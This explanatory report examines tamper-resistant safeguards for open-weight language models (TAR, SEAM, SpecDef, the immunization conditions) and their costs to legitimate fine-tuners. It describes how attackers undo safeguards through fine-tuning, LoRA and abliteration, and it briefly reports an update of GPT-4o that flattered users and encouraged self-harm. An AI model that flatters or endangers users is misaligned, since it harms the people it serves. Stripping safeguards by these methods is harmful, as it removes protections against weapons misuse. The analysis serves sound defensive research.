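# What tamper-resistant safeguards cost legitimate fine-tuners of open-weight AI models

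## What are tamper-resistant safeguards, and what could they cost a legitimate user?

A tamper-resistant safeguard is a protection that a developer trains into an AI model so that other people cannot easily train it out. It matters most for models that anyone can download, because anyone with a copy can train it further. A short training run is often enough to remove the restraints the developer put in, such as refusing to help with weapons or with break-ins to computer systems. Researchers have looked for ways to make dangerous abilities hard to restore. But hospitals, translation firms and university laboratories also use further training to adapt downloaded models to their own work, and a protection that hinders attackers may hinder them too.

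### Open weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. "Open source" is usually the wrong name for these models, because most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, guidance written jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer).

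Fine-tuning means training a released model further on new data. The user supplies examples, a loss function measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Each adjustment is called a step. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and needs several times as much memory as running the model, because the computer must also store a correction for each weight and usually running averages of past corrections.

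LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the cheap alternative. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and d columns, LoRA replaces it with

W + BA

where B has d rows and only r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is a small number such as 16. With d = 4,096, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 131,072, under one percent as many. The addition fits in a small file that people can pass around. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, a toolkit for attacking and testing safeguards, count LoRA among the methods that have put changes to a model within easy reach. That holds for attackers and for everyone else.

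Companies that serve a model over the internet usually run separate programs, called filters, that check its inputs and outputs. Customers can't turn these filters off because they don't control the machines that run them. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filters, which is why Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable. The developer also can't monitor how people use a downloaded model or recall it. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It can't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which users were downloading more than three million times a month. Any safeguard meant to keep working after download therefore has to be built into the weights.

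Hossain and colleagues use "tampering" to mean any change to a model's weights or internal states (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) that can undermine its safeguards. Fine-tuning is the best-studied method. Attackers can also remove the internal pattern associated with refusing, which is known as abliteration, or merge the model with another one. Tampering can also be accidental, as when a developer trains a model on harmless data and its refusals erode as a side effect. Legitimate fine-tuners therefore have their own reason to want safeguards that last.

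*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a work on protecting AI chips, reserves "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker has the ability and money to defeat. It uses "tamper-resistant" for measures that are too expensive for some attackers to defeat but not others. The distinction also works well for model weights, though at present their safeguards can only be called tamper-resistant. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the practical aim is to make this burdensome. A claim of tamper resistance is therefore incomplete unless it describes the attacker.

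### Models that refuse and models that do not know

Some safeguards train a model to refuse dangerous requests but leave the dangerous knowledge in its weights. Others aim to ensure the model lacks that knowledge. A developer can attempt this before the first training run, by filtering dangerous documents out of the data, or afterwards, by "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase a subject the model has already learned.

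A small set of examples in which the model complies may be enough for an attacker to undo refusal training. If the model lacks the knowledge itself, the attacker has to teach it the subject, which takes suitable material and more training. Unlearning aims to remove knowledge, but its record is closer to that of refusal training. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the leading methods of both kinds within dozens of fine-tuning steps. They suggest that later training may be unable to remove some knowledge at a deep level.

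Published claims of resistance far exceed what outside tests have confirmed. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial examples. According to the same survey, the best result in other teams' tests of methods applied after the initial training is several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, and searched over training settings for each attack. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while reducing the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth. Their experiments tested refusal, so they provide little evidence about models trained on filtered data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the main evidence on those models. Its filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300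 million tokens (word fragments) of fine-tuning, more than ten times as long as the best methods applied after training.

The two designs have different drawbacks for a lawful user. If a model has only been trained to refuse requests about weapons, a biologist can still use all of its biology knowledge, provided the model can distinguish her requests from an attacker's. If the developer has removed some of that knowledge, she can't use the removed part either.

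### A ladder of attackers

Casper and colleagues note that an attack of several thousand steps on a model of modest size may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody has established how much the need to find suitable training data slows an attacker down. Whether resistance to a given number of steps, even ten thousand, is worth having depends on who the attacker is.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) finds that developers' assumptions about attackers are often implicit, inconsistent or ungrounded. It proposes grading attackers on six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the dangerous subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Carrying out an attack with a pathogen requires all six. Removing a safeguard is a narrower task that depends mostly on skill, data and computing budget, so four rough tiers of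 attacker are enough to discuss it.

| Attacker tier | What this attacker can do | What would stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Writes prompts, and downloads altered models that others have published; trains nothing | The absence of a ready-made altered copy |
| Hobbyist with public tools | Runs an existing LoRA or abliteration script on a public dataset, with a home computer or one rented processor | A safeguard that standard scripts and settings do not break |
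| Skilled practitioner with a budget | Writes training code, tries many methods and settings, gathers data, rents several machines | A need for scarce expert data, or for more computing than the budget covers |
| Well-funded expert team | Combines machine-learning and subject expertise, produces its own data, designs attacks around the particular defence | Little short of a cost close to that of building a comparable model |

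These boundaries are not sharp, and they depend on the model's size. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, and more to fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of tampering with them comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A hobbyist who can retrain a small model at home may be unable even to load one of the largest.

Copying is a bigger problem for the ladder. Once one skilled person strips a model's safeguards and uploads the result, any casual user can download it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards are already in circulation. A safeguard that defeats all hobbyists therefore keeps casual users out only as long as nobody more skilled publishes a stripped copy.

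Tamper resistance is also useful only up to a point, because an attacker who can train a comparable model from scratch has no need to tamper with someone else's. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024), the most influential formal account of the problem, assumes that the attacker can't afford to do this, and leaves richer attackers to controls on computing power. A developer therefore gains nothing by making a safeguard more expensive to circumvent than an equivalent model is to build. The useful limit is much lower where an unprotected model of similar ability is free to download.

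### Who fine-tunes open models, and for what

Most public evidence of fine-tuning is on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face (2026) reported that it grew in 2025 to 13 million users and more than two million public models. People most often build on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, more than 113,000 models were based on Qwen by the middle of 2025, compared with 27,000 for Meta's Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report of August 2026, gives 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*.

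These counts should be treated with some caution. At 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, Qwen would have had roughly 107,000 to 113,000 at the start of 2026, no more than Hugging Face had already counted six months earlier, so the two tallies probably follow different rules. "Derivative" also includes copies that somebody has only compressed to run on smaller machines, without any training. Unsloth, a community account and the third-largest source in the August report, publishes both compressed builds and versions prepared for fine-tuning. Many of the other derivatives are experiments that nobody uses. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts a derivative as a meaningful fine-tune only if it has more than five downloads, and about half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200. The figures also leave out models that firms fine-tune on their own records and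 keep in-house. Fine-tuning of open models is clearly common, but nobody has counted how much of it is serious work.

The people who fine-tune open-weight models are often small operators. By Hugging Face's figures, unaffiliated developers accounted for 17 percent of downloads before 2022 and 39 percent in 2025, and much of their work is adapting and repackaging other people's models. They also build on one another's work. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which examined 1.86 million models, traces 146 descendants of a single IBM model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) attributes 7 percent of downloads to models at least two rounds of modification away from their origin. A weakness that a safeguard introduces into a base model can pass to its descendants and affect people who never chose that base.

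Legitimate users' needs vary a good deal. A business may want a model that handles one specialised task well, such as coding insurance claims. Speakers of a language with little text online may want a model that writes it properly. Tse and colleagues list both among the needs that sellers of closed models tend to neglect. Governments fine-tune on local data under their own laws. Other users care mainly about private hosting, because their patient files or client documents must stay on the premises. Some of them never fine-tune, so a safeguard matters to them only through its effect on the model as released.

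Safeguards pose a harder problem for safety researchers, some of whom need to alter a model's weights to study how it works inside or how its alignment fails. Security teams adapt open models to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems, which is lawful work but close to a subject that a developer may want to restrict. Capability evaluation is the extreme case, because it can change the weights in the same way an attack does. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss, trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The team trained one version with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats, and another on hacking exercises. Both versions fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI could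 run such a test on a copy made before any safeguard was added, but an outside evaluator has only the released model and must break the safeguard to find out what the model can do without it.

### Three costs

A safeguard can make a model worse in at least three ways, and a model can have one of these problems without the others. M₀ denotes the original model, and Mₛ denotes the same model with the safeguard.

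The capability cost is the general performance that disappears when the developer adds the safeguard, before any user has trained anything. If U(M) is a model's score on a set of general tests, then

capability cost = U(M₀) − U(Mₛ)

The fine-tunability cost concerns what happens next. Let A(M, D, b) be the best score that a user can reach on a harmless task D by fine-tuning model M with a training effort b, where effort means a fixed amount of data and computing. Then

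fine-tunability cost = A(M₀, D, b) − A(Mₛ, D, b)

Finding each model's best result requires a separate search for good training settings, since settings that suit the original may work poorly for the safeguarded version and so exaggerate the gap. A fair comparison also includes both models' scores on D before training. If the safeguarded model was ten points behind before training and is still ten points behind afterwards, it has learned just as much as the original, and the gap comes from ability it had already lost.

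The domain knowledge cost is the same difference on lawful subjects close to the restricted one. If N is a test of such a subject, say ordinary virology where the developer has restricted the enhancement of viruses, then

domain knowledge cost = A(M₀, N, b) − A(Mₛ, N, b)

At b = 0 this gives the knowledge missing at release, and at larger values it gives what is still missing after the user has tried to restore it. A vaccine laboratory could accept a large gap at release if a week of training closed it.

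A safeguard can leave a model's general capability intact and still make the model harder to fine-tune. Suppose a developer releases a safeguarded model that scores 70 percent on a general examination, the same as the original. A legal-aid office fine-tunes both versions to sort tenants' letters by type of legal problem. Both start at 40 percent on this task. After 1,000 steps, with the best settings found for each, the original reaches 88 percent and the safeguarded model 55. The capability cost is zero, and the fine-tunability cost is 33 points. The office could not have foreseen this from a release note that listed only examination results. If the safeguarded model reaches 88 percent after 10,000 steps, the gap in scores closes, but the office has paid for ten times the training. A figure for fine-tunability cost is therefore hard to interpret without the amount of training at which it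 was measured.

### The immunization conditions

Rosati and colleagues drew similar distinctions early on. They call a model "immunized" against harmful fine-tuning if it meets four conditions, which they state in terms of the number of training steps an attacker can run.

Resistance comes in two strengths. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness f and a highest acceptable level φ. Under strong resistance, the immunized model M* stays within the limit however long the attacker trains:

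f(M*ₜ, D_harmful) ≤ φ for every number of steps t

Under weak resistance, the attacker eventually crosses the threshold φ, but the defender tries to make this take more steps than the attacker's budget allows. Practical work aims for weak resistance. *Representation Noising* (2024), which presents one of the better-known defences, states the goal as maximising the smallest number of steps a successful attack needs.

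Stability requires the immunized model to perform about as well as the original on harmless reference tasks. Generalization requires the defence to work against harmful examples its designer did not use, because attackers will bring their own. These may be new examples of the same kind of harm or examples of a different kind, which are much harder to defend against.

Trainability is the condition that speaks for the legitimate fine-tuner. Take any harmless dataset D_ok, train the immunized model on it for t₁ steps and the original for t₂ steps, and the two should reach about the same performance g with nearly the same effort:

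g(M*ₜ₁, D_ok) ≈ g(Mₜ₂, D_ok), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

where ε is the delay the defender is willing to tolerate. A model that satisfies this has little or no fine-tunability cost. Rosati and colleagues add sensible advice about testing it: choose tasks on which the model does poorly until somebody trains it. If it already does well, there is little left to learn, and damage to its ability to learn will not show.

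None of the four conditions mentions subjects close to the restricted ones. Read strictly, "any harmless dataset" includes harmless virology data, but in practice a tester picks a few datasets. The ones the paper recommends come from a collection of text-generation tasks, such as turning text into structured data, and have little to do with any restricted science. A defence could pass on all of them and still leave a model of little use to a vaccine laboratory.

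Later papers still use this framework. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) defines its goal as making harmful tasks hard to learn while keeping other tasks learnable and preserving the model's original performance, and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports "benign utility and trainability" alongside resistance. But trainability was optional from the start. Rosati and colleagues observe that a model nobody can train on anything is still safe from harmful training. They worried that leaving the condition out would put people who only want to do harmless training under strong pressure to undo the defence. The legal-aid office in the example might do that to get its letters sorted, and if it then shared its working model, any casual user could download a copy without the safeguard.

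## Why would blocking an attacker's training also hinder a legitimate user's?

A legal-aid office that wants to sort tenants' letters and an attacker who wants weapons instructions can run the same fine-tuning program. Both download the weights, load a dataset and let an optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, reduce the loss on it. In its simplest form, each step is

θ_new = θ − η g(θ, D)

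where θ stands for all the model's weights and D for the user's data. The gradient g holds one number per weight, which gives how fast the loss on D would rise if that weight increased. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

This rule does not depend on who is training the model or why. The user's purpose affects the weights only through D, and D affects them only through g. The developer of an open-weight model chooses θ once, at release, and the user chooses everything else: the data, the learning rate, the optimizer and the number of steps. A tamper-resistant safeguard is therefore meant to be a starting point from which training on harmful data achieves nothing useful but training on harmless data still improves the model. An attacker and a vaccine laboratory that train on the same papers with the same settings will get the same result, whatever θ the developer chooses.

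### How much the two kinds of training share

Let g_a be the gradient on harmful data and g_b the gradient on harmless data. A small step on the harmful data changes the loss on the harmless data by about

−η (g_a · g_b)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. If both gradients push the weights broadly the same way, the sum is positive and the harmless loss falls too. The expression is the same with the roles swapped, so a step on harmless data then also lowers the harmful loss.

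In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) measured how much the two kinds of gradient overlap in an unprotected model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They computed gradients for one weight matrix in the middle of the model, using 100 batches of harmful questions and answers and 100 batches from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. They then found the directions along which these gradients varied most. The two groups differed clearly along the first direction but overlapped so much along the second and third that they looked inseparable. Wang and colleagues offer this overlap as a partial explanation of why harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

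So a safeguard can use some signal to distinguish harmful fine-tuning from legitimate fine-tuning, at least when the datasets differ as much as Alpaca and harmful questions do. We can infer little from this comparison about how much signal remains between vaccine research and weapons research on the same virus.

The idea of using this signal comes from *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson and colleagues, 2023), which used an older and smaller kind of language model. Wang and colleagues describe the method as a search for weights that are easy to fine-tune for harmless tasks but form a local optimum for harmful ones. At a local optimum, every small step makes the loss worse, so an optimizer that starts there gets stuck. Later designs also aim to make harmful training fail, but they differ considerably in how they treat harmless training.

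### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the method of Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It trains the model against simulated attackers. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard that need not resist tampering. To restrict knowledge of biological weapons, for example, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model until its internal states on restricted text resembled random noise. The main phase then repeats this cycle:

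1. Start from the current weights and simulate an attack, by fine-tuning for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
2. At points along the attack, compute a tamper-resistance loss, which is high where the attack is succeeding, and the gradient that would reduce it.
3. Return to the weights as they were before the attack and compute the gradient of a retain loss, which measures damage to performance on harmless text.
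4. Adjust those weights using a weighted sum of the two gradients. This is one step of the outer loop.

For restricted knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 outer steps, which amounts to 48,000 steps of simulated attack. In symbols, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

λ_TR · E[ℓ_TR(attack(θ), D_TR)] + λ_retain · ℓ_retain(θ, D_retain)

E is the average over the simulated attacks, ℓ_TR is the tamper-resistance loss on restricted data D_TR, and ℓ_retain is the retain loss on harmless data D_retain. The two λs weight these losses, and for biology and cybersecurity the team used 4 for resistance and 1 for retention.

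Computing the gradient exactly would require tracing how each starting weight affects all 64 steps of the attack, which is impractical for a model with eight billion parameters. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to each weight.

How well the safeguard resisted tampering depended on the tamper-resistance loss used in training. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible, it shot up in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell back. They had more success rewarding high entropy on restricted text, which means the model spreads its predictions so evenly over possible next words that it is close to guessing. This eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step of the attack. For safeguards based on refusal, they used a different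 loss, which favours refusing over complying after the attack.

The retain loss combines the ordinary prediction error on harmless text with a penalty for changes in the model's internal states on that text since the main phase began.

TAR's objective evaluates ℓ_TR after simulated fine-tuning but ℓ_retain before any fine-tuning. It therefore rewards a model for being good at harmless tasks at release, but it has no term for the immunization framework's trainability condition and doesn't simulate fine-tuning by legitimate users. A TAR model may still learn harmless tasks well as a by-product, but only a separate test can establish that.

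There is also reason to expect some damage. A simulated attacker can make progress in 64 steps because it can build on what the model already has, such as knowledge of general biology and the ability to follow a technical argument. To keep the attacker's entropy high, the outer loop has to find weights from which restricted text is hard to relearn despite these abilities. One way is to change the internal features that restricted biology shares with lawful biology. Longer attacks can reach weights further from the starting point, and more varied attacks can reach weights in more directions. Training against either rules out some starting points that would otherwise have been acceptable, probably including some that disturb the shared features least.

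Stronger simulated attacks make a model more resistant to tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps and found that models trained against longer ones held out for longer against a 1,000-step test attack. Adding another type of attack, which had beaten earlier versions, to the simulation reduced the average score on restricted biology questions across 26 test attacks from 44.9 to 35.2 percent, where guessing gives 25. There is less direct evidence that stronger simulations also put more pressure on shared features, and this report infers it from the training objective. The clearest sign that the two goals compete is that raising λ_TR, the weight on tamper resistance, from 1 to 4 improved resistance but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 62.5 to 54.7 percent.

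When an attack on a TAR model fails, the attacked model is usually poor at everything else too. A lawful user whose training data happens to include restricted material can therefore end up with a bad model. TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, acknowledge this and say that such users must keep the material out of their data.

Legitimate users may not notice restricted content in their own training data. Researchers building one safeguard discovered after their first release that their supposedly harmless dataset, a public collection of instructions, contained a significant amount of restricted content. They had to clean it and train new models. A hospital fine-tuning on twenty years of laboratory notes could easily miss such content too, and may not even know which subjects the developer restricted, or how broadly.

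### Making harmful training ruin the model

The side effect seen in TAR is the main purpose of SEAM, a method from Wang and colleagues. SEAM ties harmful and harmless learning together, so that training the model on harmful data also destroys its general ability. This leaves the attacker with a useless model that either refuses requests or produces nonsense.

The tie is a term that the developer adds to the loss:

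ℓ_sd = cos(g_a, g_b)

The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Minimising it pushes them towards opposite directions. A harmful step changes the harmless loss by −η (g_a · g_b), so once g_a · g_b is negative, every step towards the attacker's goal raises that loss and makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

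The method has two more terms. The first raises the model's loss on harmful answers before release, so an attacker must take more training steps, which damage the model. The second trains the model to refuse harmful prompts. It also stabilises the process. When Wang and colleagues left it out, the model's general performance fell close to guessing before any attack. Minimising a cosine between gradients would normally require computing second derivatives across billions of weights, so SEAM estimates them by comparing gradients at slightly shifted weights.

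In the standard attack, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the protected Llama 2 on 1,000 harmful examples. Its average score on four general tests fell from about 51 percent to 42.7 percent at a moderate learning rate, and to 25.8 percent at twice that rate, where its answers consisted of stray short words and punctuation. The unprotected model stayed at about 50 percent at both rates and became thoroughly harmful.

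Fine-tuning on clearly harmless data does not trigger this trap. A step along g_b lowers the harmless loss as usual, and because the gradients are opposed, it also raises the harmful loss, so the user's training may strengthen the safeguard. In theory, this makes the method better for legitimate users than TAR.

The trouble starts when harmless data resembles harmful data. Suppose a laboratory's dataset has a gradient that is a blend, with a share p pointing along g_a and the rest along g_b. Let both have length 1 and a cosine of −c. One step then changes the harmless loss by about

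−η [(1 − p) − p c]

With fully opposed gradients (c = 1) and p = 0.2, the bracket is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so general ability improves at 60 percent of the speed that clean data would give. At p = 0.5 it stops improving, and at higher values of p training makes the model worse. With less sharply opposed gradients, say c = 0.25, the break-even point rises to p = 0.8. This is a sketch for a single small step, and real gradients change during training, but it suggests that users working close to the restricted subject would see slow learning well before collapse.

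In the first of two relevant experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on Alpaca mixed with harmful examples. With 20 percent harmful data, the protected model's general score was 50.8 percent, against 50.9 before training, and its harmfulness score was 9.5 percent, against 76.6 for an unprotected model. Light contamination evidently does not trigger a collapse, and the model still refuses harmful requests. But the experiment did not measure how well the model learned the new material, which is what should suffer if the sketch is right.

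The second experiment comes closer to testing look-alike data. The team fine-tuned the protected model on 2,000 prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless, paired with harmless answers. The model's general score rose slightly, from 50.8 to 52.4 percent, and it refused fewer safe requests.

This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The team used LoRA, which hardly triggers the safeguard even with harmful data. Harmful LoRA runs left general scores between 43.6 and 48.6 percent, far above the levels that full fine-tuning can reduce them to. The prompts are also an easy test because they resemble dangerous questions in their wording, as when someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program. A virologist's data resembles dangerous data in substance, which is likely to affect the gradient more.

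In another test, Wang and colleagues built SEAM using seven categories of harmful content and attacked it with seven others. The model still collapsed, to 26.6 percent at the highest learning rate. Defenders need this kind of generalization, but it also means that training on data well outside the examples used to build SEAM can trigger the collapse. The only data used to limit that effect was a sample of 4,000 general instructions from Alpaca, and Wang and colleagues leave the choice of a better harmless dataset to future work.

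A developer could try to protect virologists by adding ordinary virology to that dataset. SEAM would then have to make the gradients from two very similar bodies of text point in opposite directions. The more similar the texts are, the less SEAM can separate their gradients, and if the datasets are identical, the cosine similarity between the gradients is 1 regardless of the model's weights.

A legitimate user who triggered a collapse could download the model again, but would lose the training run and have to find out which examples caused the problem. Repairing the damaged copy is unlikely to work, since Wang and colleagues found a collapsed model extremely hard to restore even with 10,000 harmless examples.

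### Slowing down all training

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use optimization theory to study what determines how many steps training takes, and which of those factors a developer can still control after release. (Domenic Rosati also led the work on the immunization conditions.) They find three possibilities.

The developer could start the model at a bad local minimum, which is close to what Henderson and colleagues had in mind, but theory suggests that such points are rare in large networks and impractical to find. The developer could instead increase the distance between the released weights and the weights the attacker wants. But pretraining has already brought a large model close to good solutions for most tasks, and attempts to increase the distance have not worked well. The remaining option is to change the curvature.

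Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Its upper limit is the smoothness constant L, the smallest number for which

‖∇ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for any two settings x and y of the weights, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. High curvature forces small steps. Take a model with just two weights and the loss ½(L x² + y²), which describes a valley that is steep along x and shallow along y. A step of plain gradient descent multiplies x by (1 − ηL) and y by (1 − η). If η is greater than 2/L, x grows at every step and training diverges, meaning that the loss climbs instead of falling. With L = 1, a learning rate of 1 reaches the bottom in a single step. With L = 10,000, the learning rate has to stay below 0.0002, and at 0.0001 it takes about 6,900 steps just to halve y. The steep direction dictates the pace for the shallow one, even if the user only cares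 about the shallow one.

Better optimizers reduce this penalty but don't remove it. Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent has the best possible guarantee, on convex (bowl-shaped) losses, for a method that uses only gradients. To bring the loss within ε of its minimum, the guarantee requires

k ≥ √(2L ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

steps, where θ₀ is the starting point and θ* the solution. Suppose that ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε is 5,000. With L = 1 the bound is √10,000 − 1 = 99 steps. If L rises 10,000-fold, it becomes √100,000,000 − 1 = 9,999 steps, about 100 times as many. At one second per step, a job of under two minutes takes nearly three hours.

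The same factor applies whether the training data is about recipes, tenants' letters or nerve agents, because the subject affects the formula only through the distance and L. For plain gradient descent on losses that need not be convex, the corresponding bound is far worse, growing with the square of L. These are worst-case guarantees, so a particular run may need fewer steps.

Rosati and colleagues derive an algorithm called SpecDef (spectral deformation) from this analysis. A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and these factors are called singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a factor α and adds neighbouring layers that shrink the same directions to compensate. As a simplified example, replacing "multiply by 3" with "multiply by 30,000, then by 0.0001" gives the same answer, but raising the second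 number by 0.0001 now doubles the output. Rosati and colleagues prove that enlarging a singular value raises a lower bound on L proportionally, though the bound also depends on the data and the rest of the network.

The compensation leaves the model's outputs unchanged apart from rounding, so the model loses almost no capability. When the team multiplied singular values by a thousand, a hundred thousand and a billion, no score on four standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning changed by more than one point. Applying the procedure to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

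In practice, SpecDef can prevent training altogether rather than just multiply the user's bill by 100. Many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about one in a million. If L is so high that only a smaller rate would be stable, every rate the user can choose either makes training diverge or has no effect. With α = 10,000 on five layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, training on restricted biology diverged within about ten steps at each of the five learning rates tested. A developer can't easily impose a moderate delay instead by choosing a smaller α. Rosati and colleagues found that, below the level at which training diverges, larger gradients can make common optimizers learn faster.

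All four scenarios in the main experiments are attacks: relearning restricted biology, harmful fine-tuning of a chat model, restoring an image model's ability to generate nudity, and teaching an image model a painter's style. The general benchmarks test the model as released, so they can't show whether it has become harder to fine-tune. According to the theory, though, the method would almost certainly hinder training on harmless data too, and Rosati and colleagues list as a limitation that it prevents training on any kind of data.

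One of the attacks, which tried to teach an image model Van Gogh's style with a small LoRA, is also close to a test of harmless use. Van Gogh's work is long out of copyright, and hobbyists do this kind of training for fun. The protected model failed to learn the style in 50 passes through the data, and at some of the strongest settings it produced only black images. The legal-aid office would presumably have similar trouble training a protected model.

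SpecDef may also affect people who never fine-tune. Many users compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, so that it fits on a smaller machine. Rosati and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that compressing a SpecDef model immediately destroys its numerical stability. The layers SpecDef adds also take up memory. When the team treated every layer of a 360-million-parameter model, the model grew to 876 million parameters, though treating only a few layers would add much less.

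Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef mainly for settings without an adversary, where it could stop users from accidentally removing a model's refusals. They prove that it offers limited protection against informed attackers. It therefore hinders training most for people who don't try to defeat it, including nearly every legitimate fine-tuner.

### Global resistance and resistance to harmful data

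SpecDef gives global resistance, meaning the protected model is hard to train on any data. TAR and SEAM aim for data-specific resistance, which would make the model hard to train on harmful data without affecting other training. Legitimate users need data-specific resistance, but it is much harder to guarantee.

A developer can establish global resistance by computing the singular values of a model's weight matrix and enlarging them before release. This raises the curvature, and the resulting bound applies even to data the developer has never seen. Rosati and colleagues also considered two other routes, bad local minima and distance. These could naturally differ from task to task, because both depend on where the solution for a particular dataset lies, but both work badly. Raising curvature works because a developer can do it without reference to any dataset, and for the same reason it hinders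 legitimate users as well as attackers.

A data-specific guarantee would have to cover every harmful dataset an attacker might assemble and every harmless one a customer might bring. Developers can't list all of these datasets, so they have to work from samples. Resistance must generalize from the sampled harmful data to other kinds of harmful data, as SEAM's did across categories, without extending to harmless data, some of which may resemble the sample more than other harmful data does. Experiments can check this only for the datasets they include.

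The boundary between blocked and allowed training also can't be sharp. The gradient of a mixed dataset is the weighted average of the gradients of its parts, so replacing a few examples changes the first step only slightly, and a short training run will usually end with nearly the same weights. A safeguard that blocks training on one set of papers about a pathogen will therefore tend to obstruct training on a set that differs by a handful of papers, even if those few made the first set dangerous. Loosening the safeguard to allow training on the second set also makes it easier for attackers to train the model.

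So far, only experiments support the data-specific designs, and some of the results have been poor. When Rosati and colleagues varied the learning rate, every earlier defence they tested against relearning, including TAR, failed at some ordinary setting. That comparison did not include SEAM. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future work could align the raised curvature with the directions in which harmful data pushes the weights, building on the approach of *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. That might spare the legal-aid office, whose letters have little in common with pathogen research. A vaccine laboratory would benefit less, because much of its data pushes the weights in those directions too.

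## How much general ability is lost before anyone fine-tunes?

The loss of general ability is the only one of the three drawbacks that affects people who never train a model. It is also the easiest to measure, since it only requires running ordinary tests on the model with and without the safeguard. Even so, results differ widely for TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attacks. Its developers found a moderate loss in 2024. An outside team that tested a released TAR model in 2026 found a severe one.

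### What TAR's developers measured

Tamirisa and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2024, and made three versions, each with one kind of knowledge restricted. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, leaving out the subjects related to the restricted knowledge. The scores below therefore show how each restriction affected the rest of the model's knowledge.

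| Restricted knowledge | Original model | With TAR | Points lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 54.7% | 12.6 | 30% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% | 56.5% | 11.7 | 27% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 7.5 | 17% |

The mean loss is (12.6 + 11.7 + 7.5) / 3 = 10.6 percentage points. The last column adjusts for guessing, because each question has four options and random guessing scores about 25 percent. The original model scored 67.3 percent, which is 42.3 points above chance. The biosecurity safeguard removed 12.6 of those points, or about 30 percent.

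In return, the TAR model became much harder to retrain on biology. On the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge closely related to weapons work, the original model scored 70.5 percent. The TAR model averaged only 35.2 percent after attempts to retrain it.

The version of TAR that protects refusals scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of ten, after 100 extra steps of ordinary instruction training to improve its general performance. The original model scored 8.1. Tamirisa and colleagues consider the model's abilities largely preserved because some fairly capable open models score below 6.3. But users who could have had the original would compare the protected version with that model instead.

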